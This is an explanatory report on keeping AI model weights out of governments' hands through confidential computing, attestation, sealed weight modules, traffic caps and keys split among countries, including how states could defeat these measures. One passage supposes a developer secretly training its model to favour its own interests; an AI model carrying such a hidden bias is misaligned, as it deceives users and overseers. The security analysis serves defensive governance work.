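The French developer in the Virginia example loses control of its weights once an ordinary server decrypts them. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with hardware that isolates a computation from whoever operates the machine. Serving a model this way takes six steps.

1. The developer encrypts the weights in Paris, sends the file to Virginia and keeps the key.
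2. The server opens a trusted execution environment, a compartment whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the cloud company's software never sees. The graphics chips, which do most of the calculation, switch to a matching mode and encrypt their links to the processor and to each other.
3. The processor computes a hash of the software that started in the compartment and puts it in a signed report. Each chip has its own signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. The graphics chips sign a similar report. Engineers call this remote attestation.
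4. A key server in Paris checks the signatures, the hash and the version of the chips' built-in software. If the developer has approved software with that hash, the key server sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the compartment.
5. The software in the compartment decrypts the weights and loads them into the graphics chips' memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they stay unencrypted there, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. The hardware stops other programs from reading them.
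6. Customers' questions arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

If the cloud company changed the software to save a second copy of the weights, the hash would change and Paris would withhold the key.

Companies already offer systems of this kind. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes a design that lets a developer keep control of its weights while the model runs on a customer's premises. The Canadian developer Cohere sells a sealed service called Model Vault Encrypted. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology to their services.

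The protection slows models only a little when engineers set it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, ran the same models on one server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four graphics chips and about 3 percent on eight. The calculations were no slower, but encrypting traffic between chips added delay, and each instruction from the processor to the graphics chip took about 12 millionths of a second longer. A test program that sent 181 separate instructions per step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them as one bundle. Badly configured systems lost 30 to 40 percent of their speed, and training lost 10 to 13 percent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*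 (2026) reports similar losses for answering questions, with under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology cannot protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks. Researchers have regularly found ways around it since it appeared about ten years ago. Customers of current cloud services also can't check all the software in the compartment, because the cloud company supplies some of the code that starts the compartment.

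ANSSI advises anyone who considers a cloud company potentially hostile to choose another one or use their own machines. A cloud company that obeys a secret order to extract the weights is hostile in this sense, even if it obeys reluctantly. ANSSI also concluded that confidential computing alone does not meet the section of its SecNumCloud standard on foreign laws, so it does not accept sealed servers as full protection against American orders.

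### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would store the weights and do all the calculation inside a single tamper-resistant device. It would take in questions and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small devices that work on this principle. A weight module would have to contain a whole AI chip, which is much harder to protect.

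Gekker and colleagues describe a design that puts the weights in a store the device can write only once. Fixed circuits stop the weights from reaching the area that handles questions and answers. The device has no operating system for an attacker to take over, and it erases its secrets if someone tries to open the case.

As of July 2026, such a module was probably several years from production. Leading firms estimated that tamper resistance against state attackers would take between 18 months and four years to develop. The suggested limit on lost speed, under 10 percent, is a target that had not been shown in measurements. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) covers a more radical proposal, which is to burn the weights permanently into a chip's transistors so that there is no file to copy. The developer could then never correct the model, and a state that seized the chips would have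 a working model.

A developer could get part of the benefit sooner by limiting how fast data can leave the building. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, which they hope developers can reach by 2028 or 2029. Machines that handle the weights would sit in an isolated "weight enclave" and run only software the developer has tested and signed. Hardware would cap outgoing traffic.

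If the cap were one million bits a second, a one-terabyte model, which contains eight trillion bits, would take about three months to leak out even if nobody noticed. The same cap allows roughly 20,000 words of answers a second, which is plenty for a research laboratory but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. That limit may be acceptable because the standard is mainly for models that do AI research inside the company.

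However, a cap does little against a government order. The developer sometimes has to move weights between sites, and the draft allows for this with encrypted physical media. Staff who obey the order could use the same procedure.

### A key divided among three countries

Keeping the key in a trusted country, as European regulators propose, doesn't help a developer that fears its own government. If the key is split among several holders, none of them can surrender it alone.

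Suppose an American developer chooses holders in Norway, Japan and Uruguay, and wants any two of them to be able to rebuild the key. Let the key be the number 42. The developer picks another number at random, say 17, and draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 with each step. Norway gets the line's height after one step, 59, Japan gets the height after two, 76, and Uruguay gets the height after three, 93.

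If Norway and Uruguay cooperate, they can see that the line rises 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. Going back one step from 59 gives 42. Norway alone has one point, and a line through one point can start anywhere. Real keys have up to 78 digits, and the systems that split them calculate with remainders so that a single share gives no clue to the key. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979.

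Each holder can check the attestation report for itself and send its share directly into the sealed compartment, so that the complete key exists only inside the chip. If the holders sent their shares to the developer's office, the developer would have the whole key and its government could demand it.

Dividing a key involves a trade-off between secrecy and reliability. For illustration, the table gives each holder a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure within some period and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when the developer needs its share.

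| Arrangement | Chance that the key gets out | Chance that the developer is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three holders | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three holders | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A two-of-three arrangement does better than a single holder on both counts only if the holders act independently. If Norway and Japan always made the same decision, the chance of the key getting out would be 10 percent, the same as with a single holder. Close allies of the developer's home state are therefore poor choices as holders, although they may be the only countries whose participation that state would tolerate.

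Two cooperating governments can defeat the arrangement by ordering the key holders under their jurisdiction to combine their shares. Two governments can also shut the model down by ordering those holders to withhold their shares, so a developer that divides its key gives more states a say over whether its service runs.

As with a single trustee abroad, the developer would have to destroy every other copy of the weights, including those left over from training, unless it also trained the model inside sealed chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt weights before they leave the device, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. Training on such chips would remove the need to destroy leftover copies, but it would make researchers' work harder. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA's tools for examining a running program are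 partly disabled in confidential mode, to avoid leaking the data that the mode is meant to protect.

### Whose signature does the key server trust?

Attestation depends on the chip maker. If a manufacturer vouched for a fake chip with no protection, the holders in Norway and Japan would see a valid report and send their shares. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the processor's maker, NVIDIA and Intel's attestation service among the things its customers must trust. Intel, its rival AMD and NVIDIA are all American. The United States could therefore approach a chip maker about a French model in a French data centre, without any power over the developer or the building. According to ANSSI, confidential computing does not protect against attackers who can coerce suppliers.

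There is no public evidence that a government has made a chip maker vouch for a fake chip. Such an order would resemble the FBI's demand that Apple sign software to help unlock an iPhone. American courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The holders of the key shares could protect themselves by listing the chips they had inspected at installation and releasing shares only to those. A fake chip would then need a listed chip's secret key as well as the manufacturer's endorsement.

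Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each of two rival blocs of countries. The device would lock if the processors' results differed, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to compromise the device. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Hidden flaws are a reasonable worry, since many experts suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American encryption standard.

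### Taking the machine

A host state can also seize the server. Commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and researchers have recovered protected keys by attacking the hardware directly. A government has better laboratories and more time. It could also wait until the key holders had released their shares for a routine restart, then seize the running machine.

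Secure weight modules are meant to withstand a state's attempts to extract model weights. Aarne and Petrie propose that international inspectors watch production and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state had tampered with a thousand devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them. Sampling is therefore useful against a government secretly building a whole data centre of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a model may require only one compromised device, and a sample of one in a thousand would miss a single compromised device 99.9 percent of the time. Holders of the weights would have to inspect every device that receives them.

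### Ordering new software

A state might find it easier to have the developer change the software than to break the chip. The key server releases the key to any software on the approved list, and if the developer controls the list, its government can order it to add a version that saves the weights to a disk. Attestation would still work as designed, but it would not stop the government from getting a copy.

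The remedy is to take that decision away from the developer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept an update only if a set number of independent parties have signed it, the same principle as the divided key. An American developer could then truthfully tell a judge that it cannot install an export function without signatures from abroad. The judge could order it to request those signatures, and the key holders would have to recognise that the request was made under pressure. They should have skilled staff examine what each update does, as well as checking who is asking for it.

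The main drawback is that a committee spread across several countries would delay every security fix, while ANSSI wants companies to install fixes for these systems as soon as they become available. The developer could have a few minor components approved in advance, but an attacker would look for flaws in those components.

A similar problem arises with the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic trained and released a new filter within 18 days of the June 2026 export order. If the filter runs inside the sealed software, a government can't have it removed without the key holders' agreement, but the developer can't quickly improve it. If it runs outside, the developer can improve it in an afternoon, but a government can order it switched off just as quickly.

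### Does the state need the weights?

A government can get answers from a model without having a copy of its weights. Once the keyholders have released their shares and the model is running, the government can order the developer to open an account without limits. The Pentagon wanted something close to this in its dispute with Anthropic. The cryptography would detect nothing wrong, because the government would be using the system as any customer does.

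The holders could make the key expire every week unless they renewed it, which would let them stop the model if they learned of an abuse. But they probably wouldn't learn of one, because sealed servers hide customers' questions from the developer and the cloud company. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* presents this as an advantage, since nobody can subpoena questions that the provider can't read. It also prevents the developer from seeing what an intelligence agency asks.

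The developer could build usage limits into the sealed software. To lift them, the state would have to order new software, which the holders could refuse. This works best for limits that a program can check, such as a maximum number of requests a day. A program cannot easily tell whether a summary of a thousand phone records serves a murder inquiry or the surveillance of a political party, because that depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie make the same point about malicious use generally.

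A government with unlimited use of a model could also make something close to a copy through distillation. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem even for secure weight modules. The substitute would probably be weaker than the original and would take time and computing power to make, so sealing the weights still gives the developer some benefit.

### Custody by several states

Some proposals would have governments hold the weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, describes nine countries jointly building AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allowed it, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine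 would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of all nine countries would have a switch to turn them off.

The proposal is unusual in naming the United States as the state to guard against. Its author fears that one country might take sole control and slide into dictatorship. The rule of six would stop Washington from acting alone, but five of the founders are English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, and they would need only one more country to reach six. A larger weakness is that the model has to run in a data centre. If that data centre is American and lacks dependable sealed hardware, American officials could copy the running weights, and the other countries' switches would come too late to stop them.

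*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an allied partnership that might transfer its weights to licensed organisations in each member country. Members would get faster service and some independence, but each transfer would also put a complete model in another host state. The paper compares international custody to President Eisenhower's 1950s idea of a "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material for the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency now owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, so states will sometimes accept international custody. Uranium is easier to guard than weights, though, because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place.

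Governments could cooperate on some of this work without holding any weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests shared certification authorities and agreements to recognise each other's attestation reports. This would reduce dependence on one country's chip makers, provided the authorities inspected the hardware themselves rather than relying on the manufacturer's claims.

Any such group has to decide what happens when its members disagree. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for controlling AI chips, all the main powers must sign each software update, and an update expires after perhaps three months so that nobody can keep running an old version. If the powers can't agree on the next update, a majority can extend the current one. This prevents one country from switching off everyone's chips by refusing to sign, but it also means members might extend a version with a known security flaw because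 they disagree about something else.

A developer acting alone would also struggle to find holders. A holder needs staff who can answer restart requests at any hour and examine software, and it may have to pay customers if a mistake causes an outage. Foreign spies would target it. The United States could sanction it, and sanctions can have wide effects, as they did for the French judge whose insurers stopped paying his medical bills. In return, the holder gets a fee and perhaps some prestige. Seven people from different countries do hold shares of a key that would restore the backup of the master key for the internet's address system, and five shares are enough. But the master key only proves that address records are genuine, and the machines that use it are in the United States.

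### Should a company put its weights beyond a democracy's reach?

If these designs worked, a private company could own something very powerful that its own country's courts could not open. If a prosecutor had good evidence that a developer secretly trained its model to favour the developer's own interests, investigators might need the weights to prove it. In a war, a government might need to use the country's best model without limits and have no time to persuade a foundation in Oslo. The argument that elected officials should make such decisions is stronger here than it was against Anthropic's two contract limits, because in that case the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

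The usual reply is that the state keeps most of its power. It can cut off the electricity, ban the product, fine the company, imprison its managers, and have inspectors test the model inside the sealed system. It loses the ability to take a copy, which nobody could get back and which could outlast the government that took it. Democracies limit their governments in other ways for the same reason. Aarne and Petrie observe that if AI systems came to do most of a country's fighting, whoever controlled those systems would in practice control the country. A president who could secretly copy and retrain the best model would be well placed to stop answering to voters.

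This reply is convincing only if the seal binds the company too. If the chief executive can still install any software and the government can't, the design moves power from elected officials to an unelected one, and the objection holds. The wartime objection also partly holds, because a ban or a fine is no use to a government that needs the model to work.

Choosing different holders would answer much of the objection. The developer could hold one share of the key, a court in its own country another, and a foreign institution the third, with any two enough to open the weights. The government could order the developer to surrender its share but would still have to convince a judge, who could act within hours in an emergency. The court and the foreign institution could open the weights for an investigation even if the developer refused, and the chief executive could do nothing alone. If the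 government ignored its own courts, the arrangement would protect the weights only as long as the judges refused to give up the court's share. A developer that expected them to give in would have to leave the court out and accept the objection.
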